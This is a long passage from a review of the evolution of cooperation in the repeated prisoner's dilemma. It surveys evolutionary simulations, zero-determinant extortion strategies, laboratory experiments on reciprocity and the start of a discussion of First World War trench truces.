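Tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable, at least when players make no mistakes, because always-cooperate earns the same. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomise, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if players are patient enough. A strategy includes responses to moves that its own users never make. A mutant can respond differently to such a move without losing anything, and it gains if another mutant makes the move and rewards the new response.

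For example, suppose a tit-for-tat population acquires a few players who use tit-for-two-tats and a few who use suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns 23.7 against each suspicious player because the two take turns defecting. Tit-for-two-tats earns 27 because it keeps cooperating after the opening defection. Both earn 30 against everyone else, so tit-for-two-tats spreads.

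Always-defect can be invaded in the same way, so the theorem doesn't favour defection. The theorem also assumes that players never make mistakes. Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can make a strategy stable, because every history of play then sometimes occurs, so every response is tested.

In a finite population, chance also affects which strategies spread. A mutant that earns the same as everyone else takes over a population of N players with probability 1/N. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) therefore calls a strategy "evolutionary robust" if no mutant has a probability greater than 1/N of replacing it.

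### From tit-for-tat to generosity and back

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated players who respond only to the partner's last move. Most populations ended up defecting unconditionally, but occasionally tit-for-tat spread and then gave way to generous tit-for-tat, which kept defectors out.

Tit-for-tat can make this opening because it loses so little to defectors. At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 9 from a partner who always defects, only 1 point less than another defector would, and 30 from a fellow tit-for-tat player. A defector earns 14 from tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat players therefore do better than defectors once they make up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. Players who forgive a quarter of all defections earn only 6.75 from a defector, who earns 23 from them, so they need a share of about 32%. A few mutants might reach 6% by luck, but they are unlikely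 to reach 32%. Once defectors are rare, tit-for-tat players lose more to feuds after mistakes than to defectors, and more forgiving players do better.

In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund let players take their own last move into account too, and found that win-stay, lose-shift outperformed tit-for-tat when players made errors. It treats 3 and 5 as good payoffs and 0 and 1 as bad ones. A pair repairs a mistake like this:

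| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D (slip) | D | C |
| B's move | C | C | C | D | C |
| A's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A gets 5 in round 3 and so defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. If 1% of moves go wrong, each player averages about 2.95, nearly as much as the 2.97 that two generous tit-for-tat players average. Win-stay, lose-shift also has the advantage over generous tit-for-tat that it keeps unconditional cooperation from spreading. After a slip against an unconditional cooperator it gets 5, so it goes on defecting, which lowers the cooperator's payoff.

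Win-stay, lose-shift remains vulnerable to constant defectors, who alternate between payoffs of 5 and 1 against it and average 3, while it averages 0.5. With the usual payoffs, any discounting of future rounds makes constant defection more profitable than steady cooperation. The strategy is safe for patient players only if T + P is less than 2R, and here both are 6. A slightly more cautious version, which cooperates after only 90% of mutual defections, lowers the defector's average to 2.89. Some of the reputation of pure win-stay, lose-shift therefore comes from games with a smaller temptation payoff.

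Cooperation also tends not to last. When Lorens Imhof and Nowak added steady mutation to the 1992 model, the population cycled indefinitely between cooperation and defection. While everyone cooperates, players who forgive too much do about as well as the rest, so they can spread by chance. Defectors then exploit them and take over, until another cluster of tit-for-tat players appears.

### Zero-determinant strategies and extortion

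All of these strategies offer the partner an even split. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a memory-one player can impose an uneven split. They named such strategies zero-determinant because their proof sets a determinant to zero. Ethan Akin gave a simpler proof based on how often a player changes moves.

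Over a long game, player X must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as from defecting to cooperating, give or take one switch. If X's four probabilities are p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, this means that

(p_CC − 1)v_CC + (p_CD − 1)v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD = 0.

X alone chooses the four numbers that multiply the shares. If X makes them proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs in each outcome, that combination must average zero over the game, whatever Y does.

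An extortioner uses this to claim a fixed multiple of the partner's surplus, meaning the partner's payoff above the 1 point for mutual defection. To get three times Y's surplus, X takes X's surplus minus three times Y's and divides by 26, which keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1:

| Outcome (X, Y) | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's minus 3 × Y's | X cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
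| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y can raise its own average only by raising X's three times as much, and does best by always cooperating. Play then moves between CC and DC. X leaves CC with probability 4/26 and DC with probability 7/26, so the players spend 7/11 of their rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. X averages 3.73 per round and Y averages 1.91.

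Press and Dyson simulated a player Y who adjusts its strategy in small steps to raise its own payoff, against a player X who demands five times Y's surplus. In all ten runs they show, Y ended up giving X the maximum payoff of 3.94 and getting 1.59 itself. Remembering more rounds wouldn't help Y, because X responds only to the last one. But a Y who understands X's strategy can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that X will offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. Some agents have since learned to extort through training.

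The "evolutionary opponent" in their title is a single player who adapts while X stays the same. Extortion does badly when it has to spread through a population, because extortioners then meet each other. Each demands three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. These are the long-run averages of the extortioner above and generous tit-for-tat:

| | vs extortioner | vs generous tit-for-tat |
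|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 2.62 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1.54 | 3 |

The extortioner outscores the generous player when they meet, but against either type of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would. The direct meeting determines which strategy earns more only in a tiny population, where it matters that players don't play against themselves. With two players, the extortioner wins by 2.62 to 1.54. With five or more, a generous player earns more than an extortioner in any mixture of the two.

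Stewart and Plotkin proved a more general result for the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. They studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which share the payoff for mutual cooperation but incur the larger loss when cooperation fails. In large populations, the robust generous strategies lose at most about twice as much as the partner. Simulated populations of 100 players that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When mutants could use any memory-one strategy, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

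Stewart and Plotkin also found that win-stay, lose-shift is not robust by their definition, because another strategy could replace it. Their proofs assume weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. They also simulated stronger selection, under which the best strategy depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available.

According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion does better when the two players come from separate populations. A host species that extorts from the microbes living inside it, for example, never has to play against other hosts. The paper concludes that within one population, extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution but can help cooperation emerge. Extortioners never score less than a defector they meet, so they can spread by chance among defectors, and more cooperative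 strategies can then replace them.

### Partners and rivals

Theorists now sort many of these strategies into partners and rivals. Two players who use the same partner strategy both average R. No opponent can average more than R against a partner, and if an opponent averages R, the partner does too. A rival strategy never averages less than its opponent. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner if it forgives less often than the limit in Molander's formula, while always-defect and extortion are rivals. Always-cooperate is neither, because it lets a defector average 5.

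Population size affects whether partners or rivals spread. In a small population, a player can get ahead by lowering the others' payoffs, which favours rivals. In a large population, harming a few opponents barely changes the average payoff, and partners benefit more from meeting each other.

The division is less strict for players with longer memories. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) describes "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with their own kind yet never let an opponent earn more than they do. No memory-one strategy does both when players make mistakes. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search in which a tiny fraction of the deterministic strategies with three rounds of memory were friendly rivals. One of them, CAPRI, is simple enough to state in words and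 is robust in populations of any size. Players can therefore protect themselves against exploitation without giving up cooperation, although the search assumed that they don't discount the future.

### Large populations with frequent mutation

Most early studies used about a hundred players and rare mutations, and many found lasting cooperation only when its benefit was several times what the cooperator gave up. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, attributes much of this difficulty to small populations. He made larger simulations practical by having each player choose one partner per generation instead of playing everyone.

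With 100 memory-one players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a rate of 1%, payoffs reached the maximum in every prisoner's dilemma tested, including games in which taking turns yields a higher payoff than steady cooperation. In donation games with a cost of about 95% of the benefit and players who remember two rounds, the median rate of cooperation was 54% with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

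Small populations lose cooperation through drift. When everyone cooperates, players rarely face defection, so their responses to it can become more lenient by chance until defectors invade. In a population of 100, mutation only shortens the periods of cooperation. In a population of 1,000, a moderate mutation rate maintains a variety of strategies, which slows the drift. Cooperation then lasts up to about 50,000 generations at a time, roughly 2.5 times longer than when mutation is very rare.

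Mutation also helps end periods of defection, which last until a cluster of tit-for-tat-like players appears. That takes around 100,000 generations when mutation is very rare but only a few hundred at a rate of 0.5%. Above about 5%, mutation adds random strategies faster than selection can remove them, and cooperation declines.

The result depends on how mutation works. Nowak set each probability in a mutant's strategy close to 0 a third of the time and close to 1 another third, because many effective strategies have such extreme values. When he drew the probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, many games stayed below the maximum payoff. Two earlier studies he reviews found that cooperation was harder to evolve when mutants resembled the strategies they came from. Very strong selection can also trap a population in defection, because escaping defection requires some players to copy a strategy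 that currently earns less.

Nowak also used very long games, averaging 1,000 rounds in his test of finite games, and his standard simulations allowed error rates as low as 1 in 10,000. When the minimum error rate was around 1%, some games no longer reached the maximum. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) had likewise found in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* that evolution could end in either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, how quickly players were replaced and how much they remembered.

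### Selfish players who adjust their own strategies

A player who copies others must know what they are doing and how much they earn. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied players who instead make small changes to their own strategies. Each player cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and with probability q after the partner defects. At every step, all players move p and q in the direction that raises their own average payoff against the whole population fastest. A player's learning rate determines how far p and q move.

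Whether such a player becomes more cooperative depends on the partner's degree of reciprocity, r = p − q, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always-cooperate and always-defect. If player 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds, player 2 cooperates in a share x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. In the donation game, player 1 therefore earns

bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Each extra unit of cooperation costs c and returns br₂, so cooperating more raises the player's payoff only if r₂ is greater than c/b. When the benefit is twice the cost, the partner's probability of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher after cooperation than after defection. At exactly 50 points, the player gains nothing by cooperating more or less. The threshold is this simple because cooperating always costs c. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it instead costs 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

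Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with random starting strategies and a benefit of twice the cost. When all players had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, the population approached generous tit-for-tat with about 50% forgiveness, which earned almost as much as full cooperation.

In both cases forgiveness collapsed first, because most starting strategies were not reciprocal enough to make cooperation advantageous. Fast learners also became less reciprocal. Slow learners had changed little by the time most of the others were defecting, and this preserved their reciprocity, because a player whose partners hardly ever cooperate gains almost nothing by changing its response to cooperation. In a population of only defectors, q falls 999 times faster than p at the small error rate that Wolfe and Plotkin used. The slow learners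 therefore stopped forgiving defection but still returned cooperation, much like tit-for-tat. There were enough of them to make cooperation advantageous again, and forgiveness then recovered.

To check this explanation, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. Populations that had started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when switched to a common rate, provided it was low enough. Populations that had started with equal rates still ended in defection when switched to varied ones. The outcome depended more on how much reciprocity remained at the switch than on how the players learned afterwards.

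Varied learning rates can only preserve reciprocity that already exists, so the result depends on a diverse starting population. When the benefit of cooperating was too low relative to the cost, cooperation failed however much the rates varied, and in populations of ten the outcome often depended on chance. A population with equal rates also approached generous tit-for-tat when Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to the learning, so variation isn't the only remedy. However, two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting, as Foerster and colleagues' pairs of naive learners usually did.

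## Laboratory experiments with people

The outcome of a simulation depends on how the modeller assumes players learn. Experimenters have instead paid people to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to find out how often players reach a cooperative equilibrium and which strategies they use to reach it.

### Imitating an endless game

Experimenters can't repeat a game for ever, so they keep subjects from knowing which round will be the last. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the usual method in 1978. After each round, a die roll or a computer's random draw determines whether the same two people play again, and everyone knows the probability, δ, that they will. Subjects normally earn money in proportion to their total points, so δ acts as a discount factor for anyone trying to maximise expected earnings. When one match ends, each subject starts another with a different partner.

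Subjects know that the laboratory will close eventually, which could in principle make cooperation unravel. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), finds no sign of this. Cooperation nearly disappears in the last round of matches with a known length, but it doesn't drop at the end of sessions in which matches end at random. Most subjects also understand the stopping rule. When Pedro Dal Bó asked how long a match would last on average, 71% gave the exact answer for δ = 1/2 and 56% for δ = 3/4.

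The length of a match is random, so subjects' attitudes to risk might also distort the results. Experimenters can check for this by paying subjects only for the last round. Round t is the last with probability (1 − δ)δ^(t − 1), so expected earnings are the usual discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ. Subjects who are indifferent to risk should therefore play as before, but others might not. Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues found similar behaviour whether subjects were paid for every round or only for the last.

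The method used to imitate an endless game still makes some difference. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several such methods and found that, at the same discount rate, subjects defected more and used grim trigger less when they expected longer interactions.

Raising δ seems to increase cooperation much more once subjects have experience. Early experiments suggested that δ had little effect. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, 19% of subjects cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.105 and 36% at δ = 0.895. But subjects played only one match at each δ, against a programmed partner, and the experimenters gave a prize to the best player instead of paying for each point. Later experimenters let people play many matches against each other. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers on such experiments. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their estimates imply that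 raising δ from 0 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 43% to 58% in a subject's first match, and from 10% to 75% in the fifteenth.

### Random and fixed endings

If people cooperate more when δ is higher, they may simply be responding to a longer game. To rule this out, Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared random endings with fixed endings of the same expected length. The subjects were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, δ was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so matches lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other half, they lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. Nobody met the same partner twice, and the pairing ensured that a subject's behaviour couldn't influence future partners. These are the shares of subjects who cooperated from the fourth match onwards:

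| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round (random-ending sessions) | 9% | | | |
| One round (fixed-ending sessions) | 10% | | | |
| δ = 1/2 | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | | |
| δ = 3/4 | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In the first round, subjects could expect equally long matches whether the ending was random or known in advance, but they cooperated more when it was random. By the fourth round the gap was much wider, and subjects who knew that this was the last round of the match cooperated about as rarely as those who played each other only once.

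Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs that differed only slightly. At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium with one set but not with the other. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the first set and 3% with the second. Subjects responded to the payoffs much as equilibrium theory predicts, even though few can have worked out the threshold for δ.

In a public goods experiment, however, Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues found that random endings did not raise contributions overall, although contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when the ending was fixed.

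### When cooperation is worth the risk

Even where cooperation is an equilibrium, it is a gamble for a player who doesn't know what the partner will do. Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed a simple way to measure the risk. Suppose each player chooses between grim trigger and always-defect, and thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either. The row player's discounted totals are:

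| | vs grim trigger | vs always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| Always-defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Grim trigger is at least as good if the sum of its row is at least as large as the sum of the other row. The term δP/(1 − δ) appears in both sums and cancels, which leaves

R/(1 − δ) + S ≥ T + P/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

With the usual payoffs, this strategic-risk threshold is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, higher than the 0.5 needed for grim trigger to be an equilibrium. Economists call cooperation "risk dominant" when δ is above the strategic-risk threshold. Unlike the equilibrium condition, this threshold depends on the sucker's payoff, S.

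The same totals show how confident a player must be in their partner to cooperate at a given δ. Compared with always defecting, grim trigger loses 1 point against a partner who always defects and gains 2/(1 − δ) − 4 points against one who also uses grim trigger. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the partner uses grim trigger is at least 1/(2/(1 − δ) − 3). This threshold is 100% at δ = 0.5, 50% at 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and 6% at 0.9.

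Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether people learn to cooperate when these conditions hold. They recruited 266 students at New York University, who each played between 23 and 77 matches in a single session. T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. The reward R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. The last two columns give the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a match:

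| δ | R | Cooperation an equilibrium? | Confidence needed | First match | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No | None is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | Yes | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | Yes | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | Yes | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | Yes | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | Yes | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Play in the first match was a poor guide to what people did once they had learned the game. At R = 40, for instance, people cooperated less at the higher δ than at the lower one in the first match, but over all matches they cooperated three times as often at the higher δ. After about 110 rounds of play, people cooperated in the first round of a match 6% of the time where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 22% where it was an equilibrium but too risky by the 50% standard, and 71% where it met that standard.

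Narrowly passing the threshold did not lead to high cooperation. At δ = 1/2 and R = 48, a player needed to be only 38% confident that the other would reciprocate for cooperation to be worthwhile, yet cooperation stayed at about 40%. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each subject and used it to simulate 1,000 matches. Simulated cooperation remained near 40% in this game but approached 100% at δ = 3/4 and R = 48.

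The pooled data show the same pattern. In the first round of the seventh match, 49% of subjects cooperated when cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14% when it was not. The rate was 56% in games above the strategic-risk threshold and 16% in games below it. When cooperation was an equilibrium but the game was below the threshold, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. Results varied widely even among games above the threshold. With δ = 7/8, cooperation was 86% with one set of payoffs and at most 35% with another, in which the loss from being exploited was about ten times as large relative to the gain from mutual cooperation.

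These results partly solve the folk theorem's problem of too many equilibria. Experienced people seem to need a cooperative equilibrium to cooperate at high rates, but they do so reliably only when cooperating is in their interest even if they have considerable doubts about their partners.

### Learning what to expect

Subjects' doubts about their partners depend partly on luck in earlier matches. In the pooled data, subjects whose last partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, usually a different person. A previous match that lasted 15 rounds instead of five added another 6 points. If a group starts with beliefs near the level at which cooperation becomes worthwhile, a few early encounters could therefore move it toward cooperation or away from it.

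*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 394 students chose among ten strategies in each of 25 matches and also reported which strategies they expected others to choose. Before the first match, the students could test strategies against each other on screen, and they tried 16 pairs on average. Gill and Rosokha had reported in 2024 that beliefs in this experiment strongly predicted cooperation and became more accurate with experience.

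People may also cooperate less when they play two games at once. In an experiment in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025), players could give up 2 points so that their partner gained 4. Those who played only this game cooperated 79% of the time. Cooperation in the same game was about 61% among people who also played a second, less profitable game with the same partner, and 62% if the second game was with someone else. The samples were small, but the drop suggests that experiments with a single game may overstate how much people cooperate when they have several interactions to manage.

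### Inferring strategies from choices

Researchers can't tell from a cooperation rate whether people reciprocate. If two subjects cooperate throughout a match, each could be using tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always-cooperate, because these strategies differ only in how they respond to defection.

The most common way to estimate strategies is to list candidates and assume that each subject uses one of them in every match, apart from occasional mistakes. Suppose a subject made 40 choices, of which 39 fit tit-for-tat and 37 fit grim trigger. If the probability of a mistake is 5%, the choices are (0.95/0.05)² = 361 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under grim trigger. The researcher makes this calculation for every subject and strategy, then finds the mistake rate and the share of each strategy in the population that make all the observed choices most likely. The method can use a rare defection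 in one match to infer how a subject would have responded in others.

Its main weakness is the list. If researchers leave out a popular strategy, the estimate credits its users to whichever listed strategy is most similar. To check the method, Dal Bó and Fréchette ran another experiment in which subjects specified their strategies in advance. The estimates from their choices broadly agreed with what they had specified. These are the shares that chose the three main strategies, with T, P and S as in the 2011 experiment:

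| δ | R | Always-defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 9/10 | 32 | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 25% | 36% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 12% | 35% | 30% |

In 15 of the 17 games for which the survey lists estimated or stated strategies, these three strategies account for the majority. Win-stay, lose-shift, which did well in some simulations, never had a large share, and few people used always-cooperate. People who cooperated usually did so conditionally, as the theory of repeated games requires, although many relied on tit-for-tat, whose threat to punish defection is generally not credible.

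The division between tit-for-tat and grim trigger is less certain. In the 2011 experiment at δ = 3/4 and R = 48, one estimate gives 55% tit-for-tat and 2% grim trigger, whereas subjects who stated their strategies for the same game split almost evenly between the two. The strategies are hard to tell apart in short matches because they differ only when a partner returns to cooperation after defecting.

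Researchers also disagree about whether people randomise. Yves Breitmoser argued that most experienced subjects randomise after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette replied that, after the first four matches, five simple strategies with no randomness exactly fit 84% of play in matches longer than one round. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) let subjects specify probabilities and found that most did. However, the subjects' strategies became less random over time and moved towards tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect, so the disagreement may stem partly from how much experience subjects had.

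### Known endings and steady cooperators

Backward induction implies that two selfish players will never cooperate in a match with a known last round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier data with a new experiment and found that many subjects do cooperate at first, especially when the payoffs and length of the match make cooperation less risky. With experience, subjects come to use threshold strategies, in which they cooperate as long as their partner does, but defect from a certain round on regardless. Among pairs that establish cooperation, the first defection comes earlier as subjects play more matches.

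This is backward induction happening slowly. If both players in a ten-round match defect only in round 10, each earns 28 points. One of them can earn 30 by defecting from round 9 onward. If everyone learns to do so, the best response is to defect from round 8, and so on. Each step gains only a couple of points, and defecting much earlier than one's partner lowers one's earnings. A player who defects from round 6 against a partner who would have waited until round 10 earns only 24. Subjects therefore have little reason to abandon cooperation all at once, and a typical laboratory session ends long before cooperation could unravel completely.

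*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty consecutive weekdays. For several days, the first defection in a match came earlier and earlier, but this shift stopped after about a week. Roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating as long as their partner did, although the majority exploited them near the end of matches. According to Decision Science News, players earned 84% of the maximum possible total, and cooperation unravelled in simulations without enough of these cooperators.

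The usual payoffs show how steady cooperators affect selfish players. Suppose that 40% of partners are steady cooperators and the rest defect from round 8. A selfish player who defects from round 7 earns 26 points. One who cooperates until round 10, unless the partner defects earlier, earns 32 from a steady cooperator and 23 from anyone else, for an average of 26.6. Waiting is slightly better, so selfish players have no reason to start defecting before round 8. Without the steady cooperators, waiting would earn only 23, and selfish players would keep defecting earlier and earlier.

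Kreps and colleagues had shown in theory that a selfish player may cooperate for most of a long match if the partner might be committed to tit-for-tat. Here a large minority of players really were committed to it and passed up the gain from defecting first. The selfish majority could cooperate out of self-interest only because of this minority.

### Mistakes

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people play when errors can change their moves. A match continued with probability 7/8 after each round. In most sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, so each player had about one move reversed per match. Other sessions had an error rate of 1/16 or no errors. Subjects saw their partner's actual move but not whether the partner had intended it.

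Participants still cooperated much more when the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium. In those sessions, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a single defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing. Grim trigger is neither lenient nor forgiving, and tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient.

Leniency prevents the cycles of retaliation that accidental defections cause between tit-for-tat players. If both players retaliate only after two defections in a row, an isolated accident lowers the pair's total score by 1 point and they keep cooperating. Exploitative programs had hurt tit-for-two-tats in Axelrod's second tournament, but lenient subjects did well because enough of their partners were trying to cooperate.

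When a cooperative equilibrium existed, cooperative strategies earned more on average than uncooperative ones, yet some subjects kept defecting. Fudenberg and colleagues infer from this mix of strategies that people hadn't fully learned how others were playing. A 2016 replication attempt succeeded, according to FORRT's entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in a database of replications.

Noise explains only part of the leniency. In the sessions without errors, where δ was high and cooperation very profitable, only an estimated 27% of subjects played tit-for-tat or grim trigger. When David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Anna Dreber later showed subjects intended moves as well as actual ones, these two strategies and always-defect accounted for 64% of subjects in one experiment and 28% in another. People seem to use a wider range of strategies in complicated games, even when they can identify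 mistakes.

### Hidden actions

In theory, cooperation is especially fragile when each player sees a different signal of what the other did. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared versions of the same game that differed only in what subjects learned about their partner's moves. Some subjects saw the moves themselves, some saw noisy public signals that their partner also saw, and others saw noisy private signals. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three cases. With noisy signals, their strategies were more complex and more lenient, which reduced the damage when a signal wrongly indicated defection.

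In theory, grim trigger fails under private signals because partners exploit a player who dismisses bad signals as errors. Subjects did dismiss bad signals as errors, but many of their partners did not exploit this.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) tested one of the theoretical remedies, correlating the players' private signals. Many subjects used strategies that took the correlation into account, but cooperation was no higher than with independent signals, because subjects with independent signals were more lenient. Leniency therefore lets people cooperate better under private monitoring than the strictest theorems imply, though it is less clear whether it would survive against partners determined to exploit it.

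### Self-interest or concern for others

People sometimes cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, where selfish players never would. They might also cooperate in repeated games out of concern for others, in which case the experiments would provide little evidence about selfish reciprocity.

Anna Dreber and colleagues compared how much subjects cooperated in repeated games with how much they gave in a dictator game, where one person alone decides how to divide money with another. Generosity predicted cooperation only when cooperation was not an equilibrium of the repeated game. Most subjects said that their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. Self-reports are weak evidence on their own, but these fit the subjects' behaviour.

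Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens tested more directly why people cooperate. Their subjects chose one move to use if the current round was the last and another to use if it was not. One of the two players could also make these moves depend on what the other had done. This design separates selfish reciprocators from people who like to return a favour. Subjects cooperated more when the match would continue, and few cooperated in the last round even when they knew their partner was cooperating. Luís Cabral and colleagues found a similar difference in another repeated game.

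Researchers have found no other personal trait that reliably predicts cooperation when it is an equilibrium. Evidence on risk aversion, gender and economics training is weak or inconsistent. In an experiment by Eugenio Proto and colleagues with a high δ, groups with high and low scores on an intelligence test cooperated at similar rates at first, but the high-scoring groups learned to cooperate more. This is a single result, but it would make sense if cooperating is a profitable policy that takes some thought to discover.

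The steady cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment, who refused to defect first even in the last round, are harder to explain by self-interest. Such players were far more common there than in Reuben and Suetens's experiment. For many of them, a dislike of betraying a cooperative partner seems a more likely motive than self-interest. Some may have had a selfish reason, since 400 matches among 94 people meant meeting the same players several times, and not defecting first could keep the whole group cooperative. But one player has little influence on so large a group and would give up the whole gain from defecting.

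People can also be compared with algorithms, which can be designed to be purely selfish. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran the same repeated dilemmas with people and with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. The algorithms tended to cooperate less than people, especially when cooperation was risky or not an equilibrium. People's social preferences could explain part of the gap, but so could their ability to understand the game before playing it.

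People also cooperate with partners that have no use for money. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 subjects played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI chatbot that could exchange messages with them. Cooperation was high and at first similar to the level between people in an earlier experiment. A selfish player would treat a chatbot and a person alike if both seemed equally likely to reciprocate. But the result doesn't rule out social motives, because people may respond to a friendly conversation with a chatbot as they would to one with a person.

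## Reciprocity observed outside the laboratory

Researchers set the payoffs and the chance of another round in an experiment, but outside the laboratory they have to infer both, often from the same behaviour they want to explain. This makes it hard to distinguish conditional self-interest from other explanations, even in three of the best-known cases: informal truces in the First World War, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s and food sharing among vampire bats.

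### Truces in the trenches

Between major battles on the Western Front, soldiers on both sides often avoided harming each other, a practice known as "live and let live". The sociologist Tony Ashworth described it in a 1980 history based on diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod relied on that history in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, where he argued that the soldiers were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

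In Axelrod's analysis of trench warfare, the players are battalions of about 1,000 men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Each could shoot to kill or deliberately avoid doing damage. He reasons that killing was always better in the short run, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if a major battle came, but that both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. The same units stayed opposite each other for long periods, so restraint could be repaid, whereas in most wars units move on too soon.

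Truces often grew out of restraint that both sides could see. Each side's rations came up at about the same hour, and neither fired on the men who fetched them. In some places heavy rain stopped the fighting, which didn't always start again when the weather improved. Commanders court-martialled soldiers for open agreements, so later truces were mostly tacit. The British writer Ian Hay remarked in 1915 that shelling the enemy's ration wagons would be easy, but the enemy would then shell the British ones.

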